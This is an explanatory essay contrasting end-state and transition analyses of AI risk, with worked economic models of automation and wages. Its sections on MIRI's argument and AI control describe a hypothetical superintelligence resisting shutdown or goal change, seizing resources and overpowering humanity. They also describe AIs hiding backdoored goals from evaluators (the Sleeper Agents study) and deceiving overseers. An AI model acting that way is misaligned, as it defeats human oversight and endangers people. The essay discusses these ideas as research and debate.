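# End states or transitions: two ways of analysing AI risk

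## Two ways of analysing AI risk: from the end state or through the transition

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm, from lost livelihoods to human extinction. People who study it disagree about how likely the harms are and where to start the analysis. Some use end-state reasoning, also called asymptotic reasoning, in which they start from an extreme limit of the technology, such as machines that can do all work or are far cleverer than any person, and derive what would then be true. Others use transition modelling, in which they start from the present and follow the dangers that could arise on the way, while AI can do only some things and existing governments, firms and courts still run the world.

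The difference is easiest to see on a single question: what will AI do to people who live by their wages?

### The wage question, answered twice

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell analyses AI risk from the end state. Today machines and workers depend on each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital (tools, buildings, equipment), each extra unit earns less and each hour of work becomes more valuable. Trammell argues that this has kept capital's share of income in rich countries at roughly 20 to 40% for most of their history, with the rest, the labour share, going to people as wages. Once machines can do the work themselves, extra robots stay useful without extra workers, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%. Trammell notes in a footnote that wages might still be high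 in absolute terms, but they would be a tiny share of a much larger economy. This would mainly hurt people who own nothing, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The next ten years look quite different. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a forecast by Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs. Briggs assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% and estimates that it would displace up to 9% of workers along the way, while slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. He has put the number of displaced workers at about 15 million Americans over a decade. The losses would probably be concentrated in recessions, because that is when firms have historically cut routine jobs. The consultancy McKinsey reaches a similar figure by a different method. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez,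 Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million American workers may have to change occupation in the next decade, within a range of 6 to 16 million. Little of this shows in total employment yet. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

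On these numbers, most people still live on their wages, so the important questions are who loses a job, in which year, and what else they can do. This doesn't contradict Trammell, because both answers could be true of the same economy at different dates, but they lead to different advice. Trammell advises anyone who wants a share of the automated future to start accumulating capital as early as possible, whereas a clerk who loses a job in the next recession needs unemployment insurance that lasts until the recovery. Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, calls the period between today and full abundance the "messy middle" and thinks almost nobody is planning for it.

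### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but in practice people use the term much more loosely. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), an imagined timeline of the coming years, points out that the weakest definitions require only human-level scores on particular tests, while stronger ones require AI to do anything an average person can do at a computer, or anything the smartest person can. The choice of definition can change the supposed arrival date of AGI by years.

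Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the common wording "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

Full automation means that machines can do every task in the economy at least as well and as cheaply as people. Trammell uses a slightly weaker definition, in which every good or service has at least a close machine-made substitute and capital is abundant. Under this definition, human musicians could still perform, as long as audiences accepted machine-made music as a close substitute.

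These end states can arrive at different times. AGI in a data centre cannot by itself do physical work such as cleaning a hospital. Even in office work, there may be a delay between the arrival of an AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and the day AI actually does half of them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls this delay the "diffusion gap". A superintelligence could also, in principle, appear while most people still have jobs. The length of "the transition", meaning the period between today and the end state under discussion, therefore depends on which end state is meant.

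Two more terms describe how a transition leads to an end state. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and how they happened. A ball rolling over hilly ground will come to rest in some valley, but a small push early on can decide which. Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill finds this definition hard to make precise, since a ruling group might be able to change a regime but never want to. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer possibilities remain after it. Lock-in is then a high degree of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the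 two.

### Three claims that need separate support

End-state reasoning tends to combine three claims, that AI development will reach the end state, that people can describe that state now, and that governments should base policy on the description. People can easily argue for one of these claims and feel they have argued for all three.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, make a similar complaint about economic debates, which they think conflate how capable AI will become, how it will affect the economy, and which policies are best. To try to separate these questions, they surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. Each person forecast the American economy both on their own expectations and under fixed scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run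 came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

The economists' growth forecasts vary widely even when they all assume the same AI capabilities. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. For this scenario, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the economists' 80% ranges for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. The scenario stops short of full automation, so the result doesn't refute Trammell, but it does suggest that agreeing on what AI can do gets people only a small part of the way to agreeing on what the world will look like.

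Writers differ in which of these claims they accept. Trammell describes the end state in detail and makes no claim about when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, argue in the *Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", come close to the opposite view. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they allow that a gradual route might lead to strong AGI, meaning systems that do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper, but they think the end of that route is beyond what anyone can reasonably foresee and plan for.

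So someone can consistently believe that the end state is coming and still refuse to base policy on it. The simplest reason is that policy also has to work in the years before it arrives. A government that closed its retraining programmes because machines will one day do every job might be right about the machines and still fail everyone laid off in the thirty years before then. Someone could also consistently give superintelligence only a one in ten chance of arriving and still want policy to focus on it, if a mistake there would be permanent.

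### A worked example of total risk

An invented example shows what each approach leaves out. The numbers below are made up for the arithmetic and estimate nothing.

Suppose the transition carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, and arrival at the end state carries a further, one-off chance of 20%. The chance of getting through one year of transition is 0.99, and the chance of getting through T years is 0.99^T. The chance of then surviving the end state is 0.8. Total risk is whatever remains:

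total risk = 1 − 0.99^T × 0.8

The combined risk is about 24% for a transition of 5 years and about 41% for one of 30 years. An analyst who studies only the end state will report 20% in both cases, while one who studies only the transition will report 5% for the short one and 26% for the long one. With these numbers, the transition is the larger risk if it lasts more than about 22 years.

The length also changes which work is worth doing. The table gives total risk if people manage to halve one of the two dangers.

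| | 5-year transition | 30-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 24% | 41% |
| End-state chance falls from 20% to 10% | 14% | 33% |
| Yearly chance falls from 1% to 0.5% | 22% | 31% |

In the short transition, halving the end-state danger does about five times as much good as halving the yearly danger. In the long transition, halving the yearly danger does slightly more good. Two people could agree on every probability in the example and still set opposite priorities, only because they expect transitions of different lengths.

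The formula makes the large assumption that the end-state risk stays at 20% however the transition goes. A longer transition might give people time to learn and so make the end state safer. Whether that would make the longer transition safer overall depends on the yearly risk. At 1% a year it would not, because even if thirty years of learning removed the end-state risk entirely, total risk would be 26%, compared with 24% in the five-year case. At 0.1% a year, the end-state risk would only have to fall from 20% to just under 18% for the longer transition to be safer overall. A transition that goes badly could also push the end-state risk above 20%.

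### A different quarrel from "present harms against distant ones"

An older dispute in the field is between people who study the harms of existing systems, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and people who worry about extinction later on. These two groups correspond poorly to transition modelling and end-state reasoning, respectively.

Transition modelling can concern catastrophes. A terrorist who engineered a virus with help from a system well short of AGI would be a danger of the transition, as is the 1% a year in the example above. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues wrote their scenario to illustrate dangers that don't require superintelligence, and by its second half most hiring for knowledge work has stopped.

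The end states may be near. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. By late 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, all within the decade that the Goldman and McKinsey estimates cover. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, objects to setting risks aside as too speculative. Even if this objection is right, it doesn't settle whether a speculative risk is best studied from its end point or step by step.

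### Who holds what, and where they part

Yudkowsky and Soares analyse AI risk from the end state, starting from superintelligence, and economists such as Trammell start from full automation. Others analyse the transition. Kinder plans for a partly automated economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies. Analysts who build risk models also study the transition. A risk model is an explicit chain of steps from a source of danger to a harm, with a probability or rate for each step. The two sides disagree on four points, and few of these people take an extreme position on all four.

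One question is whether the transition shapes the end state. Kinder thinks the political and social forms that emerge during the transition will largely determine what the later society is like. Yudkowsky and Soares think most routes lead to the same outcome. Trammell's position is more mixed than the end-state label suggests. He argues that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when the transition occurred, or to their heirs, so the final distribution depends heavily on the path taken.

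They also disagree about how long the transition lasts. Kinder expects it to take years and possibly decades. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay about AI and farm animals, argues that the only plausible futures are one where AI progress slows down and one where superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with no stable middle ground.

Both sides have revised their forecasts. The three *AI 2027* medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and all three moved later within months. Goldman raised its estimate of displaced workers from 6–7% in August 2025 to about 9% by June 2026.

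It is unclear how far the two approaches lead to different policy recommendations. Trammell concludes that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. Of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, 72% supported retraining. Yet Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor in calling for transparency from AI developers, independent audits and more technical expertise inside government, although the two groups disagree about almost everything that happens after 2030.

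## The case for starting from superintelligence

The best-known example of end-state reasoning about AI is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone will die. Their case depends on this outcome being easier to predict than the events leading to it, because they don't claim to know when or how it will happen.

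### Easy calls and hard calls

The book's introduction divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes its two main examples. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody can say which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. An ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be after ten minutes. In the book's chess example, someone playing Stockfish, the top chess program, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

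It is usually hard to predict when something will happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. He was right, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. In 1903 the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the arrival of superintelligence similarly hard to predict and conclude that governments have to act without knowing the date.

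AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes it as an easy call that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default if they build it. The book acknowledges that easy calls are sometimes wrong, and its last chapter mentions Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

These predictions are easy because we know something that applies to nearly every route. For the lottery, it is the number of losing tickets; for the ice cube, thermodynamics; and for Stockfish, a long record of games. So Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable knowledge about superintelligence.

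### The argument in five premises

MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025 and written independently of the book, covers the same ground in order and much more briefly. Its argument has five premises, some about the limit of the technology and some about how developers build AI today.

1. Developers are trying to build AI that can do anything a person can, and progress will not stop at the human level. *(The aim concerns the present; the missing ceiling concerns the limit.)*
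2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently. *(Limit.)*
3. Current training methods will not reliably give it the goals its developers intend. *(Present methods.)*
4. With almost any other goals, it will have reason to take resources from people and stop them interfering. *(Limit.)*
5. If it comes into conflict with humanity, it will win. *(Limit.)*

The argument that AI won't stop near human-level intelligence is largely about hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not easily give people larger brains, because widening the birth canal too far would interfere with walking, but an AI developer can often just connect more chips. MIRI also cites the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

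MIRI uses "pursuing goals" to mean only that an AI keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whatever it feels, if anything. Any long project runs into obstacles, so a system that can finish long projects has to be persistent and good at getting round obstacles. Being switched off or having its goal replaced would be an obstacle to almost any goal, so the system doesn't need a separate instinct for self-preservation to resist either one.

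The premise about training is based on how modern AI is built. Engineers write a learning procedure rather than writing the AI's behaviour line by line, and the procedure adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. This selects for good behaviour during training, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compares this with human evolution. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but once people could make Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to junk food. He expects the helpfulness of current AI to be a similar by-product that serves its purpose only until the AI has more options.

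The premise that a superintelligence would come into conflict with people does not assume malice. People depend on air, water, sunlight and land, which are useful for almost any other project, and they could also build a second superintelligence with different goals. Some optimists reply that even a far superior agent gains from trading with weaker ones. MIRI answers that the stronger party has no reason to trade when it gains more by taking over, and points out that people stopped trading with horses once they had cars.

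MIRI suggests that humanity would face, at a minimum, something like a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people and never rest. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance at the same rate, because experiments take time, just as a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. It expects a fast thinker to get by with fewer experiments, as the designers of space probes do, by planning carefully and running simulations first.

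The premise about training is the only one of the five that is wholly about present methods. If researchers found a reliable way to choose an AI's goals before anyone built a superintelligence, the argument would fail. MIRI accepts that such methods may exist in principle but thinks that finding them could take several generations of researchers, so it wants governments to ban superintelligence in the meantime. The "easy call" about the end state therefore includes a forecast about the transition, that the field won't learn enough in time.

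MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. For a chain of five premises to be 90% likely, each premise must be about 98% likely on average, given the ones before it. Someone who finds every premise convincing, but only 90% likely given the ones before it, would put the whole chain at about 59%, well below MIRI's estimate.

Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but he is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would fail to serve its creators. He thinks this doubt barely matters for policy, since a 10% chance of extinction is already enough reason not to build it. That seems right for anyone who thinks waiting has little downside. People who expect large benefits from superintelligence, or think enforcing a ban would be dangerous, have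 more reason to care whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

### Analysing programs that nobody could run

Yudkowsky was reasoning from idealised limits long before the book. *Unbounded analysis*, his article for the explanatory website Arbital, describes the method of working out how a program would behave with more computing power than could physically exist.

His main example is chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. The number of sequences is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but far too large for any real computer. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

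Shannon's program was still useful, because it showed what kind of work chess involves. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because a player's next move doesn't follow from the position the way each line of a calculation follows from the last. Anyone who understands Shannon's program can see why this second argument is wrong, even without a computer that could run it.

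Yudkowsky thinks the study of AI alignment, meaning how to give AI the goals its developers intend, is closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI, even on an impossibly large computer. He argues that if people can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, they can't solve it with less. In practice, this means asking researchers for something precise enough to program. For example, defining the best chess move as the one with the most "ideal goodness" doesn't solve the problem without a way to calculate ideal goodness.

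A difficulty with this reasoning is that developers now build very capable systems without such understanding. For example, they trained programs to write essays without anyone having to explain how to write one. MIRI would probably answer that developers can check an essay by reading it but can't check a system's goals that way. If so, the lack of an unbounded solution matters much more for goals than for abilities.

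The article acknowledges other weaknesses. Mistakes are easier to miss because nobody can run an unbounded program. It is also easy to assume away the hard part of a problem. For example, an AI that wants to build a successor that shares its goals could check what the successor would do by simulating it exactly. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, so this solution doesn't cover the more interesting case of an AI building something more capable than itself.

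Yudkowsky's related "omnipotence test" is to ask whether an AI would do something disastrous if it suddenly became all-powerful. Suppose an AI's goal is to reduce the number of complaints a company receives. A weak version might write more helpful replies, while an all-powerful one could stop customers from complaining at all. The weak version is harmless only because it lacks the means to do worse. Reasoning from the limit is attractive because a designer can learn this without forecasting how fast AI will improve. But many useful systems would fail the test, including ones far too weak to hurt anybody, so it is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous now.

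The most important idealised agent in this tradition is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI treats every world that a computer program could generate as one it might be in. It starts by giving simpler worlds more weight, updates these weights as it makes observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over time. *Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed, partly because it let researchers say exactly how an AI's goals differ from its designers'. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and nothing in its definition refers to what the designers hoped the signal would measure.

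### Universal AI as a formal end point

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, uses the same agent as a fixed reference point for thinking about the future. It describes a scale of machine intelligence with AIXI, or "Universal AI", at the top.

The report defines AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. The bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. An ASI system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

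The scale itself is the Legg–Hutter score, which Hutter developed with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. It averages an agent's performance over all computable worlds:

score = sum over all worlds of 2^(−K) × (expected total reward in that world)

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the world, so simpler worlds count for more. In an invented example with only two worlds, the simple one has K = 3 and a weight of 1/8, and the complex one has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple world and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.113. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple world and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores slightly less, about 0.106. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but another agent can beat it in a particular world.

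Genewein and colleagues want this end point because forecasts from current trends are fragile. They estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product, rounded down, is about tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", or ten-billion-fold in a decade. But if the true rate were fivefold, the ten-year figure would be about ten million, a thousand times smaller. In the report's terms, extrapolation approaches superintelligence "from below", while Universal AI bounds it "from above" and so doesn't depend on an estimated growth rate.

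The bound is loose, however. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and simple approximations need enormously more computing power for small gains. Any real superintelligence would fall between AGI and AIXI, and the theory doesn't determine where. The report also lists constraints that apply to every machine, including the speed of light, the energy cost of computation and the need to run many experiments in real time. From these it concludes that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but that the constraints don't determine whether one could, for example, cure ageing.

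Universal AI gives some support to the premise that intelligence has no ceiling at the human level, but none to the premises about goals, because AIXI will maximise whatever computable reward its designers specify. That could include a reward for cooperating with people, if somebody could specify one. The original theory also places AIXI outside the world it acts on, so AIXI cannot represent itself as something that people might damage or modify. This makes it an awkward model for studying whether an AI would resist being changed, although a 2025 extension of the theory addresses part of the problem.

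DeepMind's report analyses the transition when it considers how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence. It examines four routes (more computing power and data, new algorithms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves AI) and the bottlenecks that could slow each one. The report uses the end point to limit what it considers, and its predictions have to come from elsewhere.

### Whether extinction is an easy call

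Some critics reject the idea that end points are easier to predict. One, commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, calls it a cop-out that reverses the usual pattern, in which predictions get worse further into the future. Another commenter replies that scientists can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100, even though nobody can predict the weather two months ahead.

The reply shows that some end points are easier to predict, but not that superintelligence is one of them. Climate scientists know the physics that constrains average temperature and can check their models against past climates, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

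A better objection is that the general principle is right but supports only some predictions about superintelligence. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that flying machines were possible, and he was right even though his designs were wrong. Similarly, human brains show that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be strange if they were the best that physics allows. These examples, like those of Szilard and the Wright brothers, support the prediction that somebody will eventually build a machine smarter than people. But the analogy with flight doesn't help predict how that machine would treat people.

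The lottery is a closer analogy, since MIRI compares possible futures to tickets and says most of them lose. MIRI rightly points out that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, while developers train AIs hard for particular behaviour. Even if only one possible goal in a million is safe, the chance of getting a safe one depends on how well training selects for it. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise about training, which is a claim about present methods that people can investigate now.

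Critics of that premise often point out that today's language models not only understand what people want but mostly do what they ask. MIRI and those who agree with it reply that they always expected obedience from systems too weak to seize power. In their view, observing such systems is like testing a politician's honesty by giving them power in a board game when they know they are being watched.

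This is a fair point about how little good behaviour proves, but it creates an asymmetry, because MIRI also cites bad behaviour by current systems as a warning. One of its examples is Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which an AI kept secret instructions hidden while researchers evaluated it. The experiment is good evidence that hidden goals could escape detection, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training creates them, because the researchers had put the instructions there themselves.

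Sympathetic readers tend to accept a weaker conclusion. In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with the book except that he would add "probably" before "dies". Jakub Kraus, writing in Lawfare in December 2025, thinks the thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

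### If systems near human level come first

Kraus's last question is also the main one for researchers in AI control, which means getting useful work from an AI that might be hostile while preventing it from doing serious harm. They expect AI to be about as capable as human experts for a period, perhaps several years. If they are right, superintelligence will arrive in a world that already has millions of human-level AIs, and an argument that skips this period leaves out something important even if its conclusion is correct.

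MIRI mostly skips the transition. *The Problem* claims that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outperforms people at it almost immediately. That is roughly how AI overtook Go professionals, but chess is a clear counterexample. Programs played chess for decades before one beat the world champion, as Yudkowsky's own history of computer chess implies. AI also took years to go from poor to expert at writing and programming.

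However, there may never be a clear "human-level" stage. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. This could make control easier or harder, depending on the tasks. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but clumsy at deception would be very useful under human control, while one with the opposite abilities would be dangerous.

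The case for using this period depends on when AIs start plotting against people and when a plot could succeed. If they start long before they could succeed, researchers can catch weak AIs plotting and test remedies. If they start long after, people will have highly capable AIs that are not plotting and can help with alignment research. The worst case is that both happen at nearly the same time, which critics see no strong reason to expect unless progress is extremely fast.

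Yudkowsky argues that however slowly AI improves, the safeguards still have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. Other MIRI supporters doubt that anyone can say much about the transition in advance. Plans for it tend to assume that researchers will notice the warning signs, that companies will slow down in response and that AI will do trustworthy safety research, and the same bad luck or bad management could make all three assumptions fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a more moderate plan, which is to wait until dangerous AI is closer and better understood before deciding what to do. It reports that MIRI considers this as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

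The first reply doesn't show that the safeguards will probably fail. Engineers often test a machine in one place and find that it works in another, so the risk of failure depends on how different the two situations are. They would be very different for an AI that behaves well only because it knows it can't win, but might not be for an AI that isn't plotting.

Both sides expect the first AIs that try to deceive their evaluators to be bad at it. MIRI worries that people will see these clumsy attempts and conclude that the problem isn't serious. Control researchers hope to catch the attempts, show them to sceptics and use them to find out which training methods stop the plotting.

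## What economic models of full automation show and assume

Economists who reason from an end state suppose that machines can do all the work and ask who would get the income. They usually leave aside whether AI will turn against people. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in December 2025, started the best-known recent argument of this kind, and readers can check much of it with school algebra.

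### Why inequality has corrected itself so far

Trammell and Patel's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute heavily, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel accept both observations but think he was wrong about the past, because capital has earned less per unit as it has become more plentiful. They compare its owners to a few people who own every oasis in a desert. Any one owner can get richer by digging another oasis. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income shrinks and everyone who drinks the water benefits.

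Whether capital behaves like this depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the amount of capital firms use per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of equipment. If a 10% rise leads firms to use 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. As capital accumulates, the capital share of income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1, and the labour share does the opposite.

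Most evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust, at least for the United States. They also point to the roughly steady growth of the leading economies. If machines could already build more machines without much help from workers, every improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, and these economies would have accelerated for centuries.

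### The production function

The standard formula for an economy with a fixed elasticity of substitution is

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a sets how much weight capital has. If owners and workers each receive what an extra unit of their input adds to output, then

capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Suppose a is 1/3 and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, so the capital share is 33%. Capital per worker then rises 100-fold. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, so K^ρ rises from 1 to 10 and the capital share rises to (10/3)/(10/3 + 2/3), or 83%. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, so K^ρ falls to 0.01 and the capital share falls to about 0.5%.

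| After capital per worker rises 100-fold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share (initially 33%) | 0.5% | 83% |
| Output per worker | 1.5 times as high | 16 times as high |
| Wage | 2.2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Yearly return on a unit of capital (initially 33%) | under 0.01% | 13% |

With σ = 0.5, the owners have 100 times as much capital but together earn about 2% of what they did before. With σ = 2, the labour share falls from 67% to 17%, but the wage quadruples. The labour share can therefore collapse while wages rise, and much of the argument about Trammell and Patel confuses the two.

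They claim that advanced AI and robotics will move the economy from the first column to the second, and then towards a capital share of 100%.

### How inequality would grow

A Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

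They expect the real figure to be worse, because people own different assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. Company shares would gain much more, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9.

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no bad luck, income inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps 0.95. But wealthy people tend to save more, and they can buy into fast-growing private companies that small investors can't. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Small differences in return compound. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 8% a year and the other at 5%, the first will be about 17 times as rich as the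 second after a century.

Today wages interrupt this process. Someone born with nothing can work and save, and a poor country can import machines that make its cheap labour more productive. Full automation removes both of these ways to build wealth, and Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones.

### A rising share and a share of 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour and that the capital share of income will rise. He doesn't accept that the share will therefore approach 100%. For that to happen, owners would have to keep adding capital forever, and they will do so only while another machine earns enough to cover its yearly loss of value plus the return savers want for waiting.

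In the example with σ = 2, the return on capital is 1/9 + 2/(9√k), where k is capital per worker. As k grows, the return falls towards 1/9, or about 11%. If machines lose 5% of their value each year and savers want 4%, the return never falls to the 9% hurdle, so accumulation never ends. If fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so that they lose 20% a year, the hurdle is 24%. Accumulation then stops when capital reaches about three times its starting level, with the capital share at 46%. Albrecht's own illustration for cutting-edge AI hardware is a hurdle of 33%, at which accumulation in this example would stop almost immediately.

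He describes three scenarios, which the example can reproduce:

| Albrecht's scenario | σ | Hurdle | Capital stops growing at | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the historical pattern | 0.5 | 9% | 2.4 times its start | 17% |
| B: easy substitution with a limit | 2 | 24% | 3 times its start | 46% |
| C: labour's share goes to zero | 2 | 9% | no limit | approaches 100% |

The shares in the table come from the invented numbers. Albrecht himself suggests 30 to 40% for the historical pattern and perhaps 50 to 70% for scenario B. He thinks Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to scenario C, even though an economy heading for C would still spend a long time in something like B.

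Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone isn't enough. His argument about obsolescence is weaker because, unlike rust, obsolescence happens when the same money buys a better machine. Suppose 15 points of the 24% hurdle exist because the price of a given amount of machine power falls 15% a year. After five years that amount costs 44% of its original price, so it only has to earn about 10.6% of that original price to clear the hurdle. That is below the 11% floor, so accumulation starts again. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle returns to 9%. A permanent shortage of something else, such as land or energy, which Albrecht also mentions, would be a better reason to expect a limit.

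His point about timing is stronger. Even if capital accumulates forever, the labour share in the example falls to 1% only after capital per worker has grown about 39,000-fold. That takes 40 years if capital grows 30% a year, but about 217 years at 5%, well past the end of the 22nd century.

Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses this kind of reply in *Dos Capital*. He asks why anyone would measure how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has already replaced labour entirely. This is a fair comment on the end state, but Albrecht is asking whether and when the economy would reach that state, and assuming full replacement doesn't answer that question.

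### Positive wages, negligible share

Albrecht also mentions perfect substitution, where σ is infinite, and says that labour would then be worthless however much capital existed. But with σ infinite, the formula above gives output of K/3 + 2L/3, so each worker still adds two-thirds of a unit, no matter how many machines there are. The labour share goes to zero only because the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays the same.

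In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches the same additive form from much more general assumptions. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and feeding people, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, which need not. If bottleneck work doesn't expand, its price explodes. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because doubling everything else is of little use while the food supply stays fixed, but people may keep doing some supplementary work.

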